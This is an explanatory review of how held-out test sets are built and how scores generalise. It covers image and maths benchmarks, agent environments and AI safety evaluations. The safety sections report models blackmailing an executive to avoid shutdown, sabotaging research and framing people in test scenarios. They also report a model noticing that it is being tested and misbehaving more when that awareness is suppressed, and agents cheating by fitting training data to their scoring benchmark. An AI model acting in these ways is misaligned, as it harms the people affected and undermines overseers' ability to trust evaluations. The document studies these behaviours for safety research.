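One way to check a good score is to have new people recreate the test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for two collections of labelled pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). For ImageNet, they took new photographs from Flickr, which the original team had also used, and chose ones from a similar period. New crowdworkers then checked the labels under the original instructions. Models trained on the original ImageNet scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new test images than on the old ones. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the smaller collection, the drop was 3 to 15 points.

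Recht and colleagues concluded that the new test images were probably just slightly harder than the old ones. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. If scores had dropped because researchers had spent years adjusting their models to do well on the old images, the newest models should have improved much less on the new images than on the old ones.

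*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains how this happened despite an effort to match the difficulty. Recht's team showed each candidate photograph to about ten workers, measured how many agreed with its label, and chose new photographs with the same rates of agreement as the old ones. But ten workers give only a rough estimate, and the new candidates included many more unclear pictures. Some of these got high ratings by luck and ended up in the new test.

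The same mistake is easy to make with agent tasks. Suppose a team wants new tasks that a reference agent solves half the time. Only 10% of its candidate tasks meet that target, and the agent solves each of the other 90% a fifth of the time. The team gives the agent four attempts at each task and keeps the tasks it solves exactly twice. Because the harder tasks are so common among the candidates, they make up 79% of the tasks kept, and the agent's true success rate on the selected tasks is about 26%. When the agent is later scored on these tasks, the 24-point drop from 50% to 26% looks like an origin gap even though there is none.

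Engstrom and colleagues showed each of the old and new photographs to 40 workers. On average, 85.2% of workers agreed with the old labels and 80.7% with the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points models had lost remained unexplained. New labellers may account for some of that remainder, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of other small differences between the collections.

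*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a new version of the school maths benchmark GSM8k. Human writers produced its 1,205 problems without help from language models. GSM1k matches GSM8k in the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8k problems, so the new problems were apparently no harder.

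Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. The models whose scores dropped most also tended to be the most likely to reproduce the text of GSM8k problems, which suggests that they had memorised part of the test. Even these models had learned some real arithmetic. The small model Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of the new problems.

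GSM1k is a good test for memorised problems, but it can't show whether models depend on the style of GSM8k. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems as examples and imitated them so closely that people trying to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If a model had learned a habit that works on GSM8k's style of problem, the habit would work on GSM1k too. Writers who had never seen GSM8k would provide a stronger test of whether scores depend on where the problems came from, but their problems would probably differ in more ways, making it harder to match the difficulty.

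## Can safety training look general because the tests resemble it?

Developers also train models to behave well. A safety test typically gives a model a chance to lie, sabotage something or help with a crime, and measures how often the model takes it. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), safety training rests on the assumption that the good behaviour developers reinforce will carry over to real situations, tools and surrounding software that the training did not include.

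Resemblance between training and test is a bigger problem for safety tests than for tests of skill. If a coding agent has learned only the habits of one pipeline, its users find out when it fails to fix their programs. Safety tests stand in for rare situations that nobody has written down, so ordinary use may not reveal the problem until something serious happens. A model can also decide not to blackmail anyone because it has realised that it is being tested, whereas realising this wouldn't enable it to fix a program. And as with the CoinRun coin, a model could get the same score whether it learned not to coerce people or only learned to refuse when it finds a compromising email next to a plan to shut it down.

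### Training on scenarios like the test

In 2025, Anthropic published tests of what it calls agentic misalignment. The model works as an agent in a fictional company and comes across a harmful way to advance its goals. In one scenario, it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour away. It reports the average rate of misbehaviour across scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the model used in most of these experiments, misbehaved 22% of the time. Its pretraining had finished before the tests were published, so its pretraining data could not have included descriptions of them.

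The team first tried training on scenarios very similar to the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. A language-model judge kept only transcripts in which the assistant rejected the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered the misbehaviour rate only to 15%.

The researchers then improved the responses by generating them with extra instructions, such as to act transparently and oppose deception, which they removed before training. The new responses reasoned more about ethics, whereas the old ones had often just ignored the opportunity. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of the same kind.

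In a third dataset, which looked quite different, the user has the dilemma and asks for advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and says the people responsible for the grid should choose the threshold. The model has no tools in these conversations and nothing to gain from giving bad advice.

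| Training data | Size (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, selected for good behaviour | 30 | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, better-reasoned responses | 29 | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, better-reasoned responses, larger set | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 | about 1% |

The last two rows did equally well on the test, though their data differed in cost. Anthropic also runs an automated audit, in which one model plays out many different situations with the model under test and another grades the results. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on these held-out measures. The model trained on advice had the best overall result in an older version of the audit. In CodeGym, imitating solution programs similarly raised the score inside the pipeline but not outside it.

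### What did the training and the tests share?

The test-like training scenarios and the tests may not have come from one pipeline, since Claude wrote the scenarios and Anthropic describes the test settings as handbuilt. But they share a company and a plot, in which an agent with a strong goal finds a convenient way to do wrong. The closest parallel is Parmar and colleagues' experiment, in which new writers reproduced the patterns in the examples they had seen.

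The advice conversations weren't fully independent of the tests either. Kutasov and colleagues started that pipeline with a summary of their concern, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests. Claude then wrote scenarios about that problem based on principles from its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. So the advice data targeted the same failure as the tests, but in a very different form.

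The experiment also doesn't prove that the advice worked because of the difference in form. In the last step of the advice pipeline, Claude rewrote every response to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no training. The quality of the responses therefore mattered a lot, and it may explain part of the advantage on the audits too. A fairer comparison would rewrite the responses to the test-like scenarios in the same way and use equal amounts of data.

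However, other results in the same study suggest that safety training can help even when it does not resemble the test. The researchers trained a model on documents discussing the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of them about the test scenarios. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they added tool definitions to ordinary chat environments for safety training, although the tools were useless for the requests. Behaviour on the agentic tests then improved faster during training.

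Claude models usually act as auditor and judge in the audits, and Claude also wrote the training data, so the judge could give higher scores to a related model's style. This bias would probably raise scores for both kinds of training data, so it doesn't easily explain why only one did well.

### How a better score can hide the problem

Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like scenarios risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Suppose a model misbehaves in 22% of test scenarios and in 22% of the dangerous situations that nobody tests, so the test is a good guide to the untested risk. If training lowers the first rate to 1% and the second only to 20%, the model is slightly safer, but the test now understates the remaining risk by a factor of 20. Developers also no longer see the high failure rate that would have led them to keep working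 on the problem.

Anthropic used scenarios of this kind to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but that in situations very different from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scenarios, but it fits the result of the controlled experiment.

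### Claude Sonnet 4.5 often noticed the tests

In its system card for Sonnet 4.5, a report on the new model's abilities and safety, Anthropic says the model acted deceptively twice in about 52,000 runs of the handbuilt agentic misalignment tests. Anthropic also tested the model on 100 separate synthetic scenarios "from a distribution very similar to ones we used in training", which is close to a same-origin held-out set. The model misbehaved in none of them.

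But in more than 80 of those 100, it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Other tests, including some by outside organisations, also prompted such remarks:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested | Earlier Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenarios similar to training | over 80% | not given |
| Handbuilt research sabotage | 100% | not given |
| Handbuilt financial crimes | 10% | not given |
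| Anthropic's automated audit | about 13% (including refusals on such grounds) | lower |
| UK AI Security Institute | 16.6% | 3.5% (Sonnet 4), 1.6% (Opus 4.1) |
| Apollo Research | 58% | 22% (Opus 4.1) |

Anthropic does not fully know why this happened, but expects that it is connected to its expanded safety training, which covered behaviours broadly similar to some of the tested ones. Resemblance to the training scenarios can't be the only factor, since the rates for the two handbuilt tests in the table differ by 90 points. When the UK institute directly asked Sonnet 4.5 to tell tests from real use, the model did no better than earlier models. Training may therefore have made it more likely to think about being tested, rather than better at recognising tests.

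To see whether this affected its behaviour, Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns of internal activity linked to artificial situations. Patterns for "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text" had grown stronger on the misalignment tests during training. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model remarked on tests less often. It also misbehaved more on the synthetic scenarios, in up to 8% or 9% of cases depending on the pattern. Suppressing random patterns caused no misbehaviour.

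That maximum was still below Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%. On research sabotage, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero. So noticing the tests seems to account for some of the improvement over Sonnet 4, but probably not most of it. The method is crude, and Anthropic points out that suppression may also have damaged the model's reasoning.

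The synthetic scenarios show how misleading a safety test can be when it comes from the same source as the training data. The model scored perfectly on them, and only its remarks and internal activity suggested that something other than good values might be contributing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns more generally that training on tempting test scenarios, or on examples that superficially resemble them, might make a model more aware of evaluations.

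According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company trained the model on requests from users with ethical dilemmas instead of test-like scenarios, but it still ended up remarking on tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. An early version did so less often, but the rate rose during training. Anthropic suspects that it had taught the model to think about the motives behind a prompt, which can include testing. Suppressing the patterns related to this awareness increased misbehaviour only slightly in a few settings, and Anthropic judges that awareness affected the model's behaviour less than it did Sonnet 4.5's. The company no longer relies on the agentic misalignment tests as its main evidence about this kind of risk because they provoke so many of these remarks.

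### OpenAI's test of beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found broader benefits from training on good behaviour. They had a language model write realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains. In one conversation, a user wants to update the software on a fleet of warehouse robots just to make their lights brighter. Each conversation has its own criteria for a good answer. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and ordinary data made up the rest. A comparison model had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

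On held-out conversations testing the same traits, the model trained on those traits scored 0.607 and the comparison model 0.406, a difference of 20.1 points. To see whether the improvement extended further, the researchers used 53 evaluations that were not built from the training data. Many researchers had developed these evaluations, which differed in format and grading and covered deception, cheating on programming tasks and medical advice, among other topics. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

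The gain on conversations from outside the training pipeline is about 45% as large as the gain on the pipeline's own conversations. The scores measure different things, so the difference can't be attributed simply to where the conversations came from. But the training clearly helped on outside conversations too.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also separated training and test by subject. They trained one model on beneficial behaviour in health conversations alone and tested it on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It beat the comparison model on 17 of them, by 11.3 points on average. On one test with impossible programming tasks, it scored 0.400 for not cheating, while the comparison model scored 0.136. Another model, trained without health or science conversations, improved on health evaluations, including some with criteria written by doctors.

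The improvement came from the reward rather than the conversations. With the original reward, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, it did not improve significantly on any of the ten.

### How independent were the 53 evaluations?

The evaluations had different writers, wording and formats from the training data, but some came from OpenAI itself. The researchers also chose the 15 traits from recurring concerns in alignment research, which also motivated many of the tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a test of cheating in code and a conversation about truthfulness may both depend on an underlying tendency to be honest. They don't regard this as a flaw, because they hypothesise that a few such tendencies influence behaviour in many situations. If they are right, the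 training should also help in situations that no researcher has thought of. The 53 evaluations can't confirm that directly, because they cover only situations that researchers have thought of.

The model could also have learned to recognise evaluations. To examine this, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked separately at 16 of the evaluations, which use privacy-protected data from real use of OpenAI's products. The new model did better on 14 of them, so the improvement isn't limited to artificial prompts. But the average gain on these 16 was only 3.6 points, while the overall average implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may have recognised the artificial tests, which could explain some of that difference. Ordinary conversations may also offer fewer opportunities to misbehave, which would leave less room for improvement.

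Extra caution explains a little of the gain. In the alignment tests, where a refusal often counts as good behaviour, the new model refused 23.9% of requests and the comparison model refused 13.2%. In everyday conversations, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused, the new one still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

At least two of the outside evaluations came from earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing to pursue its own aims. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained models to reason about written rules against scheming, then tested them in situations deliberately far from the training ones. They also examined whether good behaviour depended on the models' awareness of being tested, because an unfamiliar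 scenario can still look obviously artificial. One of the evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues took from this work measures deception during tool use. Scores on it improved, although their training did not target behaviour with tools.

Holding out only certain categories of harm gives weaker evidence in the same direction. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that training on examples that follow a constitution made a model safer even on categories of harm that the researchers had filtered out of those examples. But the training and test material can still share a source and style, as with the held-out task types in ALFWorld.

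### Improving several tests at once

How much training generalises may also depend on how many different tests the developers try to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods for ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks from different sources. A method's overall score was a geometric mean that fell to zero if the score on any benchmark didn't improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by fitting its training to only one benchmark.

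The agents never saw the test examples and weren't told that each problem had another, hidden benchmark. For all ten problems, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer a fully independent test of the chosen ones. They therefore ran further open-ended audits that had played no part in the selection. The chosen methods reduced the problem in almost every case, including on larger models.

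When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Chen and colleagues also detected and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. In one of the main forms of cheating, agents built training data to resemble the benchmark that would score their method.

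## How can the effect be measured, and how should a held-out set be built?

The methods that need the fewest resources compare the training and held-out environments without training any agents, and they can show only what the two sets have in common. To find out whether this overlap affects an agent's score, developers have to change the environments or train agents on environments from several origins.

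### Where did both sets come from?

A provenance record lists who or what produced each part of an environment, with separate entries for the training and held-out sets.

| Part | What to record for each set |
|---|---|
| Seeds | Random seeds, and source material such as forum questions or lists of websites |
| Prompts | The full text, including any sample tasks, and who wrote it |
| Writing model | The exact version at each step |
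| Filters | The model that attempted the tasks, the number of attempts and the rule for keeping a task |
| Verifier | Who or what wrote the tests, and which model judges the results |
| Authors | The people who designed the pipeline or wrote the tasks, and the instructions and examples they saw |

If one pipeline's output were split at random, the training and held-out sets would differ only in their seeds. A record of how each set was made can also reveal sharing that isn't apparent from the sets' names. For example, *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses altered tasks from three terminal benchmarks. The benchmarks have different authors, but GPT-5.5 planned, wrote and checked all the alterations.

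Hupkes and colleagues designed a similar summary, called an evaluation card, for language-processing research. Authors mark why they are testing generalisation, what type they are testing, how the data differ, whether the difference is natural or artificial, and at which stage of training it arises. The card has no line for who wrote the data or the verifier, so developers of agent environments would need to add lines for both.

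*When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026), a study of agents that look up stored skills, is an example of careful record-keeping. It names Claude Opus 4.7 as the writer of its 1,669 synthetic tasks and confirms that none shares an identifier with any of its 109 real tasks. It also compares 50 of the synthetic tasks with 176 real benchmark instructions. The largest overlap in wording was 0.129 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the study's alarm level of 0.5. But the reward distributions of the two sets were very different, with a gap of up to 31 percentage points in the share of rewards below a given level, which the study reports as a limitation. Two sets can therefore pass checks for copied text and still differ in ways that matter for training.

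A record can't include what its authors don't know. They may be unaware of some of their own habits, and they usually can't find out what a commercial writing model was trained on. The record also doesn't show whether a shared part affects the agent. For example, two sets might share a verifier that makes no mistakes.

### Can a classifier tell the sets apart?

Li and colleagues write that researchers have good methods for checking whether environments work correctly, but have done much less to measure how diverse or realistic they are. One way to compare two sets is to train a classifier to tell them apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure in five steps:

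1. Take equal numbers of examples from both sets and label each with the set it came from.
2. Shuffle them and divide them into two parts.
3. Train a classifier on one part to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the other part.
5. Compare this accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

If the two sets have the same distribution, the accuracy will be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, where $n$ is the number of examples in the second part. If 1,000 training and 1,000 held-out environments are divided equally between the two parts, $n$ is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 1.6 points. An accuracy above 52.6% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 89 training tasks, that threshold would be 58.7%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that the method suits small datasets poorly,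 because the examples used to train the classifier can't also be used to test it.

Image researchers have used this kind of test since 2011, when Torralba and Efros introduced it as a game called "Name That Dataset". Liu and He (*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, 2024) repeated it with large modern image collections that were supposed to be much more varied. Given a new image from one of three collections, their classifier identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they randomly split one collection into several pretend ones. A classifier could learn to tell these apart only by memorising individual images, which became impossible as the number of images grew.

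Their results also suggest that a common source makes collections harder to tell apart. Two of their six collections, DataComp and LAION, consist of images and text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Accuracy was between 62.8% and 72.1% for the four groups of three that included both, and at least 82.8% for the other 16 groups.

High classifier accuracy shows that two sets differ, but the difference may be trivial. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that classifiers like Liu and He's can rely on traces of each image's original size, which remain after resizing. When they grouped images by content, using features less sensitive to size, the groups matched the collections little better than chance. But this method may miss subtle differences in content because it isn't trained to detect them.

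Agent environments offer many such shortcuts, including folder names and the length of the instruction. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) looked for the source of the signal by training separate classifiers on one kind of information at a time, such as the depth of a scene without its textures. Developers could likewise train separate classifiers on the instructions, file layouts and tests. They could also compare the behaviour of the people or programs in an environment. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a simple classifier told real users from simulated ones 94.7% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model playing the user and the type of task.

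Two environments can also look different but behave the same way. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring the distance between two environments by how differently they respond to the same agents. To apply this to a held-out set, one would run a few agents in both the training and held-out environments and train the classifier on what the environments returned.

Two sets can differ meaningfully and still have the same origin. If a developer held out all of a pipeline's Java tasks, a classifier could identify them by the word "Java", even though they would share a writing model, prompts and verifier with the training tasks.

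Low accuracy doesn't prove that the origins are different either. Even a good classifier should score about 50% on a random split of one pipeline's output, so a score near 50% is what a shared origin would produce. It could also mean that the classifier is weak. In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026), language models classified census records as synthetic or real. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% on one dataset because it labeled everything synthetic. Gemini scored 100% on the same dataset in at least one of the two test conditions, for all three methods of making the records.

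A small sample can also hide a difference. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect made-up citations, compared real and synthetic examples and found no significant difference in simple features for six of nine types. The researchers warn that such a test can't distinguish "similar" from "insufficient data". To show that two sets are similar, they would need to choose the largest difference they could tolerate and collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

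### Changing one thing at a time

A classifier may detect features that the agent never uses. To find out whether an agent depends on a feature, developers can change only that feature, as in the CoinRun experiment with the moved coin. This gives much stronger evidence about cause than a classifier does, but someone first has to think of the right feature.

Singh and colleagues automated that step for terminal tasks. GPT-5.5 examined successful attempts at a task and listed the assumptions behind them, such as being able to write files to a certain folder. It then changed the environment to make one of these assumptions false, for example by making the folder read-only. The instruction and the tests stayed the same. The pipeline kept a changed task only if the original solution now failed, an adapted solution worked, and GPT-5.5 solved the task in at least one attempt.

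The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on tasks from Endless Terminals and tested it on original and changed versions of other tasks from the same collection.

| Training tasks | Original test tasks (%) | Changed test tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 |
| 4,000 ordinary and 4,000 changed tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 |

Ordinary training added 20.6 points on the original tasks but only 4.0 on the changed ones. The model did much better on the changed tasks, scoring 27.6%, when half of its training tasks had changes too, so they weren't simply too hard for it. However, the same pipeline made the changes in training and in the test, so 27.6% is itself a same-origin score. The corresponding improvement on changed tasks from another collection, TB-Lite, was only from 2.7% to 4.1%.

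The drop on changed tasks doesn't by itself show that training made the agent depend on the original conditions. The average score of seven other models that Singh and colleagues tested also dropped, from 84.1% to 53.4%. Qwen3-8B's score on changed tasks was about a fifth of its score on original ones both before and after ordinary training. The training algorithm also mattered, since the model reached 26.3% on changed tasks after training only on ordinary ones with ECHO, an alternative to GRPO.

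Singh and colleagues' method can find assumptions that affect an agent's commands, but it can't show whether the agent depends on complete instructions, because the instructions never change.

### Training and testing across several origins

To build a train-by-test matrix, developers train one agent on environments from each of several origins and test every agent on all of them. They don't need to guess which features matter. Xi and colleagues did this with five environments from different research groups. In the table, each row is an agent, each column is a test, and each entry is the number of points that version of Qwen2.5-7B gained or lost compared with the untrained model.

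| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

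The most useful comparisons are within a column, because all the agents there took the same test, so its difficulty can't explain the differences in their scores. Training on BabyAI raised BabyAI scores by 21.8 points, and training on other environments raised them by 10.6 on average, so about half of the gain was possible without training on BabyAI. On ALFWorld, the agent trained there gained 65.4 points, while agents trained on other environments lost 1.4 on average.

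Individual cells can be misleading. Xi and colleagues think the agent lost 18.3 points on WebShop because it had come to depend on BabyAI's list of available actions, which appears at every step. But when they trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on BabyAI, its WebShop score rose by 13.1 points. The order of training can also matter. An agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft than one trained on them in the opposite order. Developers should therefore repeat each training run if they can.

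This matrix doesn't isolate the effect of origin, because shopping and household tasks would differ even if the same people had written them. A better matrix would use several pipelines and author groups that all produce the same kind of task. Ivison and colleagues come close by comparing 13 collections of terminal tasks, but in their main comparison they tested all the agents on a single outside benchmark, which fills only one column of the matrix.

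Choosing environments by origin can help separate the effect of the kind of task from the effect of who wrote it. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a small model on six negotiation games and tested each trained version on all six. Two of the games, Calendar and Marketplace, come from the same benchmark, but one involves arranging a meeting and the other haggling over a price. Craigslist also involves haggling over a price but comes from different authors. Hua and colleagues found that transfer followed the structure of the games, with training on one game helping with similar games. This suggests that the kind of problem mattered more than who wrote it. But they put all six games into their own software with a similar scale of rewards, so the games were not completely separate in origin.

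Developers who already train on many origins can leave out one at a time. With eight origins, they would train eight agents, each on seven origins, and test each agent on the origin it hadn't seen. They should also train an agent on all eight, with the same total number of tasks. If this agent scores 60% on new tasks from one origin and the agent trained without that origin scores 50% on the same tasks, training on that origin adds 10 points.

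*LatentGym* (2026) used this method with four small games, including hangman and word ladders. Each agent trained on three games for about 650 steps and then played 100 sequences of ten tasks each in the fourth. Since all four games belong to one suite, this tests transfer to a new game rather than to a new origin. To test transfer to a new origin, developers have to leave out everything made by the same generator, pipeline or group of authors.

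### Correcting for difficulty

Comparisons between different test sets still need a correction for difficulty. The simplest case is when other models find the two sets equally hard. Suppose an agent and a reference model, which trained on neither origin, have these scores:

| | Same-origin set | Different-origin set |
|---|---|---|
| Agent before training | 30% | 30% |
| Agent after training | 70% | 42% |
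| Reference model | 75% | 75% |
| Gain from training | 40 points | 12 points |

The agent keeps 12/40, or 30%, of its gain on tasks from other origins. The origin gap is 70 − 42 = 28 points.

If the reference model's scores differ, a point on one set may be harder to gain than a point on the other. Developers can then divide each gain by the distance between the untrained agent and the reference model. If $B$, $T$ and $R$ are the scores of the untrained agent, the trained agent and the reference model, the corrected share of the gain is:

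$$K = \frac{(T_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{new}})/(R_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{new}})}{(T_{\text{same}} - B_{\text{same}})/(R_{\text{same}} - B_{\text{same}})}$$

On the same-origin set in the example, training closes 40 points of the 45-point gap between the untrained agent and the reference model, or 89%. The next table keeps the gain on the different-origin set at 12 points and changes only the reference model's score on that set.

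| Reference score, different-origin set | Distance from untrained agent | Share of distance covered | Corrected share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points | 60% | 68% |
| 75% | 45 points | 27% | 30% |
| 90% | 60 points | 20% | 23% |

A 12-point gain can therefore be a good or a poor result. If a much stronger model reaches only 50% on the new tasks, the gain is impressive. Subtracting 42 from 70 would then no longer give an origin gap, because the two sets would differ in difficulty.

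The result depends on the choice of reference model, as Hua and colleagues' scores show. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 in three of their games, before and after training on each game.

| Game | Before | After | Distance to GPT-5.1 covered | Distance to GPT-5.5 covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo (sharing camping supplies) | 0.476 | 0.503 | 117% | 33% |
| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 98% | 104% |
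| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 112% | 82% |

The raw gain in Marketplace was about 25 times as large as in CaSiNo, but as a percentage of the gap between the untrained model and GPT-5.1, the two gains were about equal. When GPT-5.5 was the reference instead, the percentage was much lower in CaSiNo than in Marketplace. GPT-5.1 scored only 0.023 higher than the untrained model in CaSiNo, so a small random error changes that percentage a lot.

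The reference model should also be fairly close to the agent in ability. On the original tasks in Singh and colleagues' test sets, GPT-5.5 scored 97.0% on Endless Terminals and 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2, a drop of 8 points. GPT-OSS-120B dropped by 51 points, from 78.6% to 28.0%. A developer who used only GPT-5.5 would conclude that the two sets were almost equally hard and attribute most of a weaker agent's drop to origin. Using several reference models and reporting the result for each is safer.

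### How uncertain is the result?

Because of the design effect described earlier, the uncertainty of a different-origin score depends mainly on how many origins the test includes. Suppose the different-origin set in the example has 1,600 tasks, with 200 from each of eight origins. The agent's gains on the eight origins are 30, 22, 18, 12, 10, 6, 2 and −4 points, which average 12. For each task, let $d$ be the score after training minus the score before. Miller gives a formula for the standard error of the average difference when tasks come in groups, which can be written as:

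$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(d_{i,c} - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of tasks, $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, and $d_{i,c}$ is the difference on task $i$ from origin $c$. The formula adds the deviations within each origin before squaring them, so if all the tasks from one origin are unusually hard to improve on, their deviations accumulate instead of cancelling.

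In the example, this gives a standard error of 3.7 points. The usual correction for having only eight groups raises it to 3.9, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 3 to 21 points. The agent therefore keeps somewhere between 7% and 53% of its 40-point gain, even if we treat the 40 points as exact. If 20% of the tasks changed from failure to success and 8% changed the other way, ignoring the grouping would give a standard error of only 1.3 points.

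*GYROval* reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. For small, grouped tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that estimates both the overall score and how much performance varies between groups. For a matrix with many agents, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach to more than two models. Miller also recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, which for a held-out set means giving the number of origins as well as the number of tasks.

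### Building a held-out set

Developers should begin by writing down the claim they want to make, because it determines what they need to hold out.

| Claim | Suitable held-out set |
|---|---|
| The agent has not just memorised its training tasks | New seeds from the same generator |
| The agent can do new kinds of task in this suite | Whole templates or environments kept out of training |
| The agent can do this kind of work regardless of who writes the tasks | Several pipelines and author groups that contributed nothing to training |
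| The agent will be useful in a certain workplace | Tasks from that workplace |

The claim should also mention what stays the same. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) does this well. Its web agent was trained on synthetic tasks on six websites and tested on human-written tasks on the same sites. The researchers call the test "in-domain" for the websites and "out-of-distribution" for the instructions, and they report results on other benchmarks separately.

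To support a claim about tasks from any author, developers should choose the writing models, source materials and people for the test before they generate anything, and keep them out of the training pipeline. If they generate all the tasks first and divide them later, the same prompts and filters will have shaped both sets. The people who write the test also shouldn't see sample tasks from training, since Parmar and colleagues found that writers reproduce the patterns in the samples they see.

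The reserved origins should differ from the training origin in all of the following: writing model, prompts, seeds, verifier and authors. A new writing model given the old prompts would still follow the old pipeline's rules about what makes a good task. Changing everything together makes it harder to find the cause of a drop in performance, but developers can look for it afterwards by changing one part at a time.

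People should write at least some of the held-out environments. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared tasks that people and GPT-4o came up with. GPT-4o's tasks were less social, less physical and more abstract, even when the researchers told it about a person's values and style of thinking. The study covered general human goals, not computer work, so the same differences may not appear in terminal tasks. But it gives developers a reason not to use language models as the only source of test environments.

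Next, developers should run the reference models and match difficulty as well as they can. They need to choose tasks using one batch of attempts and measure difficulty with a new batch, or they will repeat the selection error that affected the rebuilt ImageNet test. They should also inspect tasks that every model fails, because a faulty verifier in a new origin lowers the agent's score, which can look just like an origin gap.

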